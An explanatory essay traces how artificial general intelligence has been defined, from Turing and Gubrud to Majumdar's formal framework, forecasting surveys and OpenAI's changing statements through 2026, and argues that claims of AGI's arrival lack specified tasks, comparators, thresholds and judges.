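# Shifting definitions of AGI, subjective claims that it has arrived, and the blurred line between AGI and AI

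## Where the term came from and what a definition must contain

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with roughly the breadth of human ability. Such a machine could switch from drafting a contract to planning an experiment much as a person can. The term has no agreed definition, but the AI-testing organisation METR says in its overview *AGI* that it commonly refers to a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds people across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the leading developers, both say they intend to build AGI.

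Publicly declaring that AGI has arrived can affect company valuations, trigger regulation and change contractual rights, as Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. Yet two people can agree on everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they define the term differently.

### Turing's substitution

The difficulty of defining machine intelligence is older than the term AGI. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) began by asking whether machines can think. He dismissed as absurd the idea of answering by looking at how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", since that would settle the question by opinion poll, and instead replaced the question with a game.

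In the game, an interrogator sits apart from a man and a woman, exchanges typed messages with both, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's part. Turing's new question was whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often with the machine playing as with the man.

Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. That figure was a forecast of progress, and the standard remained the comparison with the game played by humans. He also predicted that by the end of the century, usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

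Either prediction can come true without the other. People may start to call machines intelligent when no machine has passed a test, or go on arguing after one has. Something like the second has happened. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, a March 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen that METR cites, did not settle the argument about machine intelligence.

### How AGI got its name

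Early AI researchers shared Turing's ambition. In their *Introduction* to a volume on the theory of AGI, Pei Wang and Ben Goertzel describe how early projects fell short of that ambition, including the General Problem Solver, a program that broke a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals. Most of the field then moved to separate, well-bounded problems. "Artificial intelligence" came to cover chess programs and diagnostic aids, and the older aim no longer had its own name.

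The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper on arms races written for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wanted a term for machines that could replace people in factories and armies, because people's need for rest and reluctance to fight senseless wars limit how fast a country can arm. His definition covers machines that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason from it, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise require a human mind. Gubrud added that such a system need not resemble a brain or be conscious.

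The term spread by another route. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about broad, ambitious AI under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel (2011) recalls that he emailed friends for a better title and that Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel disliked the obvious alternative, "strong AI", partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an insult to a system like the chess computer Deep Blue, and partly because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

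Goertzel also had doubts about the term "artificial general intelligence." He wrote that no real system is totally general and that nobody has a clear idea of what "intelligence" means. Legg and a colleague had gathered more than seventy definitions of it.

*Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) describes AGI in its preface, "loosely speaking", as AI systems that have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems unknown to them when they were made. The book came out in November 2006 with a 2007 copyright date.

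Both definitions depend on terms that nobody had measured. Gubrud did not specify how many phases of industrial operations a machine may fail at before "essentially any" stops being true, and Goertzel and Pennachin did not specify how much self-understanding is a "reasonable degree". Goertzel and Pennachin also explicitly include autonomy, which Gubrud's definition at most implies through the idea of replacing people. An AI military planner with no understanding of itself could meet Gubrud's definition but not Goertzel and Pennachin's.

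Goertzel and Pennachin openly acknowledge that general intelligence is "not a fully well-defined term", and Wang and Goertzel treat the exact definition of AGI as one of the questions their field exists to answer. A research programme can proceed without settling this first. In 2007 the systems in use were so specialised that none counted as AGI under any reading of "reasonable degree". The vagueness mattered little until systems appeared that qualify under some readings but not others.

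### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

The people who introduced the term "AGI" used it mainly to distinguish AI that can handle a broad range of tasks from narrow AI, which is built for one task or a small family of tasks. Goertzel and Pennachin's examples of narrow AI are systems that play chess, diagnose diseases or drive cars.

Superintelligence refers to a level of ability, that of an AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything. METR, following a Google DeepMind scheme, sets the threshold at outperforming 100 per cent of skilled humans. Level can vary separately from breadth. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, was superhuman but narrow because it could only play chess, while an ordinary adult has general abilities but no superhuman ones.

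In practice, AGI and superintelligence are hard to separate. Gubrud argued that merely reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing it, since a machine does not tire, calculates instantly and can be copied without twenty years of schooling. He expected AI to develop in uneven, unfamiliar forms and to bypass human equivalence. Some later writers merge the terms. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a piece on the US Marine Corps University's website, introduces superintelligence and AGI as two names for the same thing.

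### The five parts of a usable definition

Aguilera Briones finds that the everyday phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" hides at least three choices: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions. A definition must also specify how much better the system has to be and who decides before anyone can use it to give a yes-or-no answer.

A definition must first list the tasks and give each one a weight. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) does this with a probability distribution over tasks, written $\mu$, so that testing a system means drawing tasks at random according to $\mu$. In an invented example, a system succeeds at 90 per cent of short desk tasks and 30 per cent of month-long projects. If short tasks make up four fifths of the distribution, it succeeds at 78 per cent overall. If they make up three tenths, it succeeds at 48 per cent. With a pass mark of 60 per cent,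 the system is AGI under the first weighting but not the second.

The comparator is the group of people the system has to match. Candidates include the median adult, the well-educated adult and the best expert, which set very different standards. A machine that translates Finnish into Korean badly still does it better than almost everyone. Even careful wording can leave the choice of comparator unclear. One definition common in expert surveys, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) traces to Müller and Bostrom, requires a machine to carry out most human professions at least as well as "a typical human". A typical human would do very badly at most professions without training, so the phrase presumably means a typical member of each profession, which is a much higher standard.

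Then there is the threshold, meaning the level of performance at which the answer becomes yes. *The Relativity of AGI* uses two numbers here. One, $\theta$, is the performance the system has to reach; the other, $\delta$, is the probability of falling short that the definition will tolerate. Writing $s(\tau)$ for the system's score on a task $\tau$, a definition could demand that

$$\Pr_{\tau\sim\mu}[\,s(\tau)<\theta\,]\le\delta.$$

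In words, a task drawn at random has at most a $\delta$ chance of going worse than $\theta$. Setting $\delta$ limits how often tasks go badly, whereas an average can hide rare failures. For example, a driver who handles 99 trips perfectly and crashes on the hundredth still has an excellent average.

Conditions cover time, tools and supervision. Turing allowed the interrogator five minutes in his forecast, and an hour would be a harder test. A language model with a search engine and a store of notes may do far better than the same model without them, so its score depends partly on the harness, the software that supplies such tools during a test. Supervision raises the question of autonomy. Aguilera Briones takes no side on whether AGI must act on its own initiative, and asks only that a definition settle the point. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a machine that needs a person to set each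 step and check each result counts as AGI.

The remaining element is the judge, the person or body that applies the rule and announces the result. Aguilera Briones would record who wrote the criterion, who gains if it is met, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can verify or appeal the decision, and who may change the rule later. A company that certifies its own product may be right, but its interest in the result is a reason to want the evidence made public.

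Only one of the three early accounts has an entry for every part.

| Part | Turing, 1950 | Gubrud, 1997 | Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Any subject that typed questions can reach | "Essentially any phase" of industrial or military operations | A variety of complex problems, some of them new |
| Comparator | A man playing the same part | The human brain, and the person otherwise needed | None in the definition |
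| Threshold | The interrogator errs as often as with the man | "Rival or surpass"; "usable" | "A reasonable degree" |
| Conditions | Text only; five minutes in the forecast | None | Autonomous self-control |
| Judge | An interrogator, "average" in the forecast | None | None |

Goertzel and Pennachin deliberately left a comparator out of their definition. They preferred "general" to "human-level" because people's abilities vary so much from task to task that they doubted anyone could define a human level for machines built very differently from people.

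A definition can have all five parts and still be a poor one. Goertzel and Pennachin regard the Turing test as sufficient for general intelligence but not necessary, because a machine without a human body has little reason to be good at talking like someone with the flu. Other theorists, they note, reject even the sufficiency. Turing himself saw part of the problem. He pointed out that a man pretending to be a computer would be exposed at once by his slow arithmetic, so a machine might think in its own way and still fail the test. The five parts make it possible to judge whether a system meets a definition, but whether the result is worth knowing is a separate and perhaps permanent dispute. Aguilera Briones finds that "intelligence" at least partly fits the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of an essentially contested concept, one that mixes description with approval so thoroughly that evidence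 alone will not end the dispute.

It is fair to object that not every definition needs to meet all these requirements. Aguilera Briones accepts that people who only want a shared vocabulary can tolerate vagueness, and that a definition meant to trigger safety precautions may sensibly err towards classifying a system as AGI too early. The full requirements apply when someone announces a result and expects others to act on it.

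### Subjective, vague, unfalsifiable

People complain that AGI is subjective and vague, and that claims about it are unfalsifiable. These are different problems, and fixing one may not fix the others.

A criterion is subjective when a judge's feeling that it is met is enough to meet it, and other people have no way to check. "The soup is delicious" is subjective in this sense because when two diners disagree, a third can't show that either is mistaken. A test can rely on a human judge without being subjective. Turing's interrogator forms an impression of who is at the other end, but that impression is either right or wrong, and Turing proposed counting how often many interrogators were right.

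A term is vague if it has borderline cases. "Tall" is vague because a man of two metres is tall and a man of one and a half metres is not, but people can reasonably disagree about a man of 1.78 metres, even if they agree on his height to the millimetre. "A reasonable degree of self-understanding" is also vague, but it still excludes a chess program.

Falsifiability is a property of claims, not definitions. "It will snow here before Christmas" is falsifiable because anyone can say in advance that a Christmas with no snow beforehand would refute it. "It will snow here some day" is worded just as plainly, but no number of snowless winters could refute it. As Aguilera Briones notes, no experiment refutes a definition; a definition must instead supply conditions under which competent people can tell whether a given system satisfies it.

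These faults can occur separately. A wine critic's score of 93 out of 100 is precise but subjective. The prediction "All the children in this class will be tall at eighteen" is vague, but it would be refuted if one of them were very short at that age.

In definitions of AGI, vagueness, subjectivity and unfalsifiability tend to occur together because parts of the definition are missing. A definition with no stated threshold is vague. If the only way to apply it is to ask how impressed someone feels, it is subjective. If a speaker can choose the tasks or the comparator after seeing the results, no result can count against the claim. A company can pick the tasks its system already does well, and a sceptic can drop a task once a machine has mastered it, which is known as the AI effect. OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically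 valuable work", specified some of these parts and left others open. What happens to the term, and to the forecasts, contracts and laws that use it, when people leave these parts out or fill them in after seeing the results?

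## Why one-sentence definitions give no verdict

In *The Relativity of AGI* (January 2026), Angshul Majumdar argues that the sentence "This machine is AGI because it has human-level intelligence" is neither true nor false, because the speaker has not said which tasks count, how much each one counts or what resources the machine may use. He sets out what a complete claim would contain and tries to prove that no part of it can be left out. He is largely right that such sentences are incomplete, but some of his theorems prove less than he says.

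### A claim with every part filled in

Majumdar's complete claim has the form

$$\mathrm{AGI}(A\mid\mathcal T,\mu,\Pi,B).$$

Here $A$ is the agent, the system under test. $\mathcal T$ is the task family, the set of tasks that could come up, and $\mu$ is the task distribution, which weights them. $\Pi$ is the performance measure, a rule that gives an attempt at a task a numerical score, usually between 0 and 1. $B$ is the resource budget, which limits how much computing, memory, practice, time and outside help the agent may use. The vertical bar means "relative to". On this account, "is AGI" is incomplete by itself, like "is north of". Edinburgh is north of London but south of Aberdeen, so the phrase needs a second place.

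The formula has no symbol for what a system is compared with or who judges it. A human standard can be included only in the performance measure or the pass mark, and someone still has to apply it.

To reach a verdict, that person must also boil many scores down to one result. One way is to take the average score, which for a finite list of tasks is

$$\sum_{\tau}\mu(\tau)\,\Pi(\tau,A;B).$$

Here $\tau$ is a single task and $\mu(\tau)$ is its weight, so you multiply each task's score by its weight and add the results. The tail version instead counts the tasks that go well enough. As before, $\theta$ is the score the agent must reach and $\delta$ is the share of tasks, by weight, on which it may fall short. With $\theta=0.6$ and $\delta=0.1$, the agent must score at least 0.6 on at least 90 per cent of tasks by weight.

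This tail condition, which Majumdar calls breadth, is one of his nine compulsory axioms. The other eight require the agent to learn within a task, carry experience over to new tasks, combine skills, withstand small changes, pursue high-level goals, benefit from tools, judge its own chances of success and obey constraints. Under the tool axiom, tools must raise the agent's average score by a fixed margin, so an agent that already scores a perfect 1.0 without them cannot qualify. Formal notation makes this choice easy to spot but doesn't justify it, and presumably nobody wants to deny that a machine is AGI because it doesn't need tools.

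### Three short definitions

Majumdar argues that "human-level" sets no fixed standard because people differ so much in ability, education and access to tools. He also argues that humans are not general, because their skills suit a narrow range of surroundings and they fail at long arithmetic that is trivial for a machine. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) also question whether humans are truly general, and they call AGI a flawed concept even in its most coherent formulation.

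People vary, which is a reason to specify which people "human-level" refers to. An engineer who wants to build a "human-level" running robot can make the comparison exact by picking the median finisher in last year's London Marathon. Sociological comparisons can therefore be precise, though Majumdar dismisses "human-level" for being one. His point that humans are not general applies only to those who treat "human-level" and "fully general" as the same thing, not to someone who wants a machine that can do what people do.

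"Solves any problem" is a worse definition because some problems have no general solution. One is the halting problem, which is to decide, for every possible computer program, whether it will eventually stop. No algorithm can do that, however intelligent its designer. Majumdar argues that if the speaker excludes such problems, the definition's meaning depends entirely on that restriction, and "universal problem solver" is just a grand name for competence in a bounded domain. That is true, but a bounded domain can be enormous. "Everything that office workers did last year" is bounded, yet few people would call a machine that could do all of it narrow.

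Majumdar argues against "learns anything" using the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results about learning without any assumptions. Suppose a program sees nine digits, each 0 or 1, and has to guess the tenth. If every possible string is equally likely, every guessing rule is right half the time, including rules that look stupid. A rule can do better only if the strings follow some pattern, and which rule works best depends on the pattern. So a learner that does well in one set of worlds must do badly in another. The theorems rule out a machine that learns literally anything, but they give equal weight to worlds of pure noise, which are unlike ours, so a machine could still learn nearly everything that people learn.

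All three phrases can therefore be repaired, and the repair always consists of naming tasks, people or limits that the short version left out.

### One system, two verdicts

An invented example shows how much depends on those details. A system scores 0.95 on short digital tasks, 0.60 on day-long projects and 0.10 on physical and social tasks. An office manager might give these groups weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The average is then

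$$0.70\times0.95+0.25\times0.60+0.05\times0.10=0.82.$$

Someone who runs a hospital might prefer weights of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, which give

$$0.30\times0.95+0.40\times0.60+0.30\times0.10=0.555.$$

If AGI requires an average of 0.70, the office manager has an AGI and the hospital does not, though they bought the same product.

The tail version doesn't remove the problem. This example assumes for simplicity that every task in a group gets the group's score, and it requires success on 90 per cent of tasks. Under the office weights, the system reaches the required level of 0.60 on 95 per cent of tasks and passes. If only the required level changes, from 0.60 to 0.70, the system no longer succeeds on the day-long projects. Its success rate falls to 70 per cent, and it fails.

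| Rule | Office weights | Hospital weights |
|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 0.70 | 0.82: yes | 0.555: no |
| At least 0.60 on 90% of tasks | 95%: yes | 70%: no |
| At least 0.70 on 90% of tasks | 70%: no | 30%: no |

Majumdar shows that if the weights can be anything, the only average you can guarantee is the score on the worst task, which here is 0.10. A claim that holds under any weights is therefore very demanding, though a system that scored above 0.70 in all three groups would average above 0.70 whatever the weights. The weights can change the verdict only for a jagged system, one that is strong at some tasks and weak at others. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2026 that if AI had progressed smoothly, from mouse to chimp to human, systems might have met all the rival definitions of AGI at about the same time. Because real systems are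 so jagged, they could meet those definitions years apart.

Majumdar goes further and says that an arbitrarily small change in the task distribution can stop a system from counting as AGI. His proof doesn't establish this, since it uses a change larger than $\delta$, the share of failures that the definition allows. In the invented example, the system misses the 0.60 level on 5 per cent of office tasks, and the rule allows 10 per cent. Physical and social tasks would have to gain more than five percentage points of weight before the verdict changed. Only a system that barely passes is fragile in the way he describes. His theorem that universal robustness is impossible has a similar gap, because the proof works only if the definition allows no failures.

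Published definitions can disagree about whether the same system is AGI. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of five families of definition, only those based on performance supported the claim. It failed under definitions based on a ladder of capability levels, a psychological profile of abilities, or how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under economic definitions, the answer was unclear without evidence that AI was replacing workers. These results differ even though the facts about the systems are the same. One person did all the scoring, so someone else might judge some cases differently.

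### Certifying every program and testing one

Majumdar argues that AGI is undecidable, meaning that no program can take the code of any agent and always report correctly whether that agent is AGI, even after someone has fixed the tasks, weights, performance measure and budget. He relies on Rice's theorem, a result from 1953. If a property concerns a program's behaviour, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can detect it correctly in every case.

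Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every possible program. Programmers can still establish that a particular program has a particular property, and they do so all the time. Applying the theorem here is also a problem because it covers programs that may run for ever, whereas Majumdar's agents have to stay within a budget. If the list of tasks is finite and each attempt has a time limit, an examiner can in principle run the agent on every task and work out the result.

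In practice the examiner would test a sample of tasks. Suppose she draws 1,000 at random according to $\mu$ and scores the system between 0 and 1 on each. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, gives a probability of more than 98 per cent that her measured average is within 0.05 of the true one. That is easily enough to tell 0.82 from a pass mark of 0.70. If the true average were 0.701, she would need about 2.5 million tasks for the same confidence under this bound, so some borderline cases may stay unsettled simply because testing them would take too many tasks.

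This works only if the system has not already learned from the test tasks. When it has, Majumdar bounds the expected gap between its average on those tasks and its average on fresh ones by

$$\sqrt{\frac{2I}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks and $I$ is the amount of information about them that the system absorbed. If $I$ is 50, in the natural units of information theory, the gap is at most 0.1 for 10,000 tasks. For 100 tasks the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing.

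Majumdar also concludes that an AI can't improve itself by repeatedly certifying that its successor is AGI. That follows if the certificate has to be infallible for all programs. But an AI could test its successor on a sample of tasks, as a human engineer would. It might sometimes be wrong, but Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this kind of testing. So undecidability is a poor reason for saying that nobody can tell whether a given system is AGI, and the missing weights and thresholds are a much better one.

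### Seventy definitions of intelligence

The missing parts are harder to supply because people disagree about what intelligence is. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. The psychologist E. Boring defines intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure, while the AI researcher R. Schank defines it as getting better over time. A. Anastasi ties it to the abilities a person needs to survive and advance in a particular culture, which would make a universal test impossible.

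Legg and Hutter thought that many of the definitions in their collection, suitably interpreted, mean the same thing in different words. They picked out three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an agent interacting with its surroundings, it relates to success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and surroundings. They summarized these by saying that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They did not present this as the one correct definition, and conceded that it is hard to argue there is an objectively correct one.

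The definitions share common ground, but they can't settle whether a system is AGI because they don't specify how to weight the environments in "a wide range" or how much "ability" is enough. Legg and Hutter also built a formal measure, which gives more weight to environments that a shorter computer program can describe. But the length of a program depends on the language, or more exactly on the choice of an idealised reference computer. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) points out that this choice can make any software agent come out as optimal, so the person who picks the reference computer can decide which agent scores highest, even though the measure is fully specified in every other respect.

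A more modest approach is to use two measures instead of one. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes a definition that splits general intelligence into generality, the spread of tasks an agent can solve, and capability, how difficult those tasks can be on average. A chess engine then has high capability and low generality, and nobody has to argue about whether it is "intelligent". But a contract or law that needs a yes-or-no answer would still have to specify how much of one makes up for a lack of the other.

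### Is AGI an essentially contested concept?

*Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) is about arguments that never end even though the people having them are neither stupid nor dishonest. Two people who disagree about whether a picture is painted in oils agree on what oil paint is, and can examine the paint. If they disagree about whether the picture is a work of art, they may not agree on what a work of art is.

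He explains the idea with an imaginary championship. Teams play a game something like skittles, and each has its own style, relying mainly on speed, direction, height, swerve or spin. The champions are the team that plays best, but there are no points, no official judges and no end to the season. Each group of supporters calls its own team "the champions" and tries to win over the rest. They all understand the game, and every bowler needs some speed and some direction, but the supporters can't settle how much each quality matters because, in Majumdar's terms, they have different weights.

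Gallie lists five conditions for an essentially contested concept, and AGI meets them fairly well. First, the term must credit someone with a valued achievement, and companies treat AGI as one. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) traces the lack of an agreed definition of intelligence to conflicting values. Second, the achievement must have several parts, as AGI does with breadth, level, autonomy and learning. Third, people must be able to rank those parts differently without absurdity. Fourth, the achievement must be open to unpredictable revision, which fits a field where each new system changes people's idea of what is impressive. Fifth, people who use the term must know that others contest their use of it, and must defend it accordingly.

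But these five conditions don't distinguish a contested concept from what Gallie calls a radically confused one, where people use one word for two or more ideas and only need to tell them apart. He therefore adds two more conditions. All the rival users must accept the authority of an original exemplar, such as a famous old team whose play they all claim to continue. It must also be plausible that their rivalry sustains or improves what the exemplar achieved.

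Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI has a shared exemplar. The human mind is the obvious candidate, but a doubtful one, since Majumdar denies that humans are general, and Gubrud, who first used the term, wrote that an AGI need not resemble a brain. Competing definitions may well push researchers to work on different weaknesses of AI. But Gallie warned that a contest of this kind can do more harm than good, for instance if it splits the participants into hostile political camps.

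Toner describes three people who use the word "AGI" in conversation. One means o3, an OpenAI model, with access to tools. Another means AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a machine that works exactly like a human brain and is conscious. This is confusion in Gallie's sense, because they have three different machines in mind and could end the argument by using three names. The office manager and the hospital, by contrast, both want broad competence at human work but disagree about how much physical care matters, and more evidence about the system will not settle that disagreement.

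Much of the dispute over AGI would probably disappear if people said which machine they meant. They would still disagree about how much weight to give each criterion, which someone has to decide rather than discover.

### How far wording moves a forecast

Majumdar calls AGI timelines category errors unless the forecaster specifies the tasks and how to score them. Surveys of AI researchers show that a question's wording greatly affects the answers even when it includes a definition.

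*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers conducted in autumn 2023. Of these, 1,714 estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*. For both questions, respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. The combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

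That gap of 69 years is strange, because if an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that beat people at every task already beat them at every occupation. The gap was even larger in the 2022 survey, which gave 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but list several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, and then name a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about a surgeon may bring obstacles to mind that "every task" does not. Some respondents may also have taken the question to be about actual adoption, despite being instructed otherwise. That mistake is easy to make. *Artificial General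 Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by the research organisation RAND, for example, describes the occupations estimate as requiring economic deployment.

The form of the question also affected the answers. Half the respondents received a probability, such as 50 per cent, and estimated the number of years. The other half received a number of years and estimated the probability. Answers from the first group put a 50 per cent chance of machines that beat people at every task 17 years away, while answers from the second put it 34 years away. Both groups had the same definition, so not every wording effect reflects a disagreement about what AGI means.

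A newer round of the same survey series also found a wide gap. AI Impacts, which runs the series, collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, the 1,580 respondents gave even odds that machines could do every task by 2042 and every occupation by 2098. Both dates were earlier than before, but they were still 56 years apart. Only about 10 per cent of the invited researchers replied, and the survey's authors think it probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies.

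The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that used an unusually thorough definition of AGI. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The definition therefore specifies the tasks, a comparator, a threshold and a cost limit. The survey also makes the panel the judge, because panellists had to forecast when more than half of them would agree that such a system exists.

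The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of that happening before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The median for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, was 2047. But a footnote to the post describes the target differently, as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a much harder standard than the 90th percentile. Because the test relies on a vote, the panel could also disagree about a system that met every numerical condition.

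The panel's target leaves out physical work, so it should be easier to reach than "every task", yet the panel's date is later than the AI Impacts survey's 2042. The two surveys asked different people at different times, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the RAND researchers' conclusion that unclear definitions explain only part of the disagreement about timelines. People with similar training, looking at the same data in the same organisation, still reach very different forecasts. A shared definition would let them find out later who was right, but it wouldn't make their forecasts agree.

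### Clear from afar, vague close up

In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replied to the complaint about definitions by comparing AGI to the destination of a road trip, which can be clear from afar and vague close up. An earlier post on the forum LessWrong, *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near*, illustrates the same idea with a holiday in New York. Travellers who live far away easily agree to buy plane tickets there. As they get closer, they have to decide whether they meant the state or the city, Brooklyn or Broadway, and then which theatre and which seats.

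The chess computer Deep Blue would fail under any sensible weighting, and a machine that scored 0.95 at everything would pass under all of them. The choice of weights affects the verdict only for systems in between, so the term could still be meaningful to researchers in 2007, who could work towards AGI without choosing any. Toner similarly compares AGI to a cloud that looks like a single thing from a distance and turns to fog once you are inside it, but she concludes that the word has stopped being useful. Both views can be right, since the term may have given researchers a useful direction even if it no longer helps them judge whether a system qualifies.

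The LessWrong post argues that disagreement is a sign of being close to AGI, which is less clear. One commenter replied that people also disagree heavily about what the Second Coming will look like. Legg and Hutter had collected their 71 definitions of intelligence by 2007, when no machine was close to meeting any of the human-level ones. A dispute is better evidence that AGI is close when people agree on what a particular system can do but disagree on whether it is AGI, because that can happen only once the system meets some definitions and fails others.

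New York also has official boundaries, so a traveller can check a map to see whether she has arrived. AGI has no boundaries that everyone accepts, so comparing it to New York doesn't help the parties to a contract, or a court, decide where to draw the line.

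## How OpenAI's account of AGI changed, 2018 to 2026

OpenAI has never withdrawn its 2018 definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which was still in its charter in June 2026. Yet when Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters on September 3, 2026 that he thought AGI had arrived, he didn't try to show that the new model, GPT-6 Astra, met that definition. He gave a personal opinion and left other people to form their own. The dates fit poorly with the possible explanation that OpenAI's leaders turned to vaguer language because autonomy proved too hard to reach, although Astra would have had trouble meeting the charter's definition.

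### What it would take to meet the charter definition

An examiner testing whether a system is "highly autonomous" would have to find out how long it can work before a person needs to step in, and what goes wrong if nobody does. The charter gives no figure for "highly", though the term presumably covers software that runs a small shop for a year on one phone call a month and excludes software that needs a new instruction every two minutes. The examiner would also have to separate ability from permission. A system that stops for approval might have managed without it, just as a junior doctor who asks before prescribing may be capable of choosing the right drug. The only way to find out is to let the system run unsupervised somewhere it can't do much harm.

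Testing whether a system can "outperform humans" requires people to do the same work, preferably with graders who don't know which work is the system's. OpenAI didn't specify which people to compare the system with, whether they may use AI themselves, or what counts as doing better. If a system writes slightly worse contracts than a solicitor for a hundredth of the price, many clients would choose the system, but it isn't obvious that it has outperformed the solicitor.

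Whether a system outperforms people at "most" work depends on whether work is measured by jobs or by pay. In a town with 60 cleaners who earn £20,000 a year each and 40 programmers who earn £80,000, a system that outperforms the programmers but can't clean covers 40 per cent of the jobs and 73 per cent of the pay.

"Economically valuable work" includes physical work, since the charter makes no exception for it, so office tasks can supply only part of the evidence. The phrase also needs a date, because the economic value of a job changes over time. When machines do a job cheaply, its price tends to fall, and the jobs that still need people then make up more of the economy's value. If work is valued at current prices, machines could therefore keep improving and still fall short of "most economically valuable work." An examiner could avoid this by using a fixed list of jobs and wages from, say,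 2018.

OpenAI also didn't say who would decide what counts as AGI, though one of the charter's promises depends on that decision. The company promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that "comes close to building AGI before we do", and to help that project instead. It said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. If each reader can define AGI differently, no rival could show that it was close enough to success for OpenAI to stop competing.

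Despite these gaps, the definition is based on work, so an examiner could judge whether a system meets it using evidence such as wages, error rates and complaints. A high score in a mathematics exam would not be enough.

### Looser accounts, 2024 to 2026

By April 2024, OpenAI had a second definition on its website. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This keeps the charter's comparison with people but drops autonomy and economic work. A system that only gives excellent advice could meet this definition. But it isn't simply an easier standard, because reliable systems of limited intelligence might satisfy the charter without being generally smarter than anyone.

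The second definition never replaced the first, and journalists later used different ones in covering Astra. Business Standard used the charter's definition in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The Next Web used "generally smarter than humans" in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). In Fortune's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, Forlini (2026) recalled a definition that covered "all economically valuable work", a much broader standard than the charter's "most".

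Meanwhile Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had begun to criticize the term itself. Around the time of o1, a 2024 model, he was already calling it less useful, a remark that Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AGI is becoming a "less useful term"* linked to the company getting closer to AGI. In January 2025 he told Bloomberg that AGI had "become a very sloppy term", as PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reported. He preferred OpenAI's own scale of five levels, and said that for each level you could find people who would call it AGI. The scale kept none of the charter definition's wording, but a company can still define levels and test for them, which it can't do with an impression.

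The same month, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*). It is odd to be confident of building something while calling the term for it sloppy. Perhaps he had a clear idea of AGI himself and thought that other people didn't.

In August 2025 CNBC asked Sam Altman about AGI and the company's new model, GPT-5. "I think it's not a super useful term," he said, according to Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI, is ‘not a super useful term’* (2025). This time he did not offer a scale to replace it. Late that year he suggested that AGI might already have "whooshed by", as Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AGI might have already whooshed by* put it. In February 2026 he reportedly told Forbes that a claim of his about AGI had been a "spiritual" statement. Such a statement can't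 be measured, so by this point his account of AGI rested on an impression rather than a definition.

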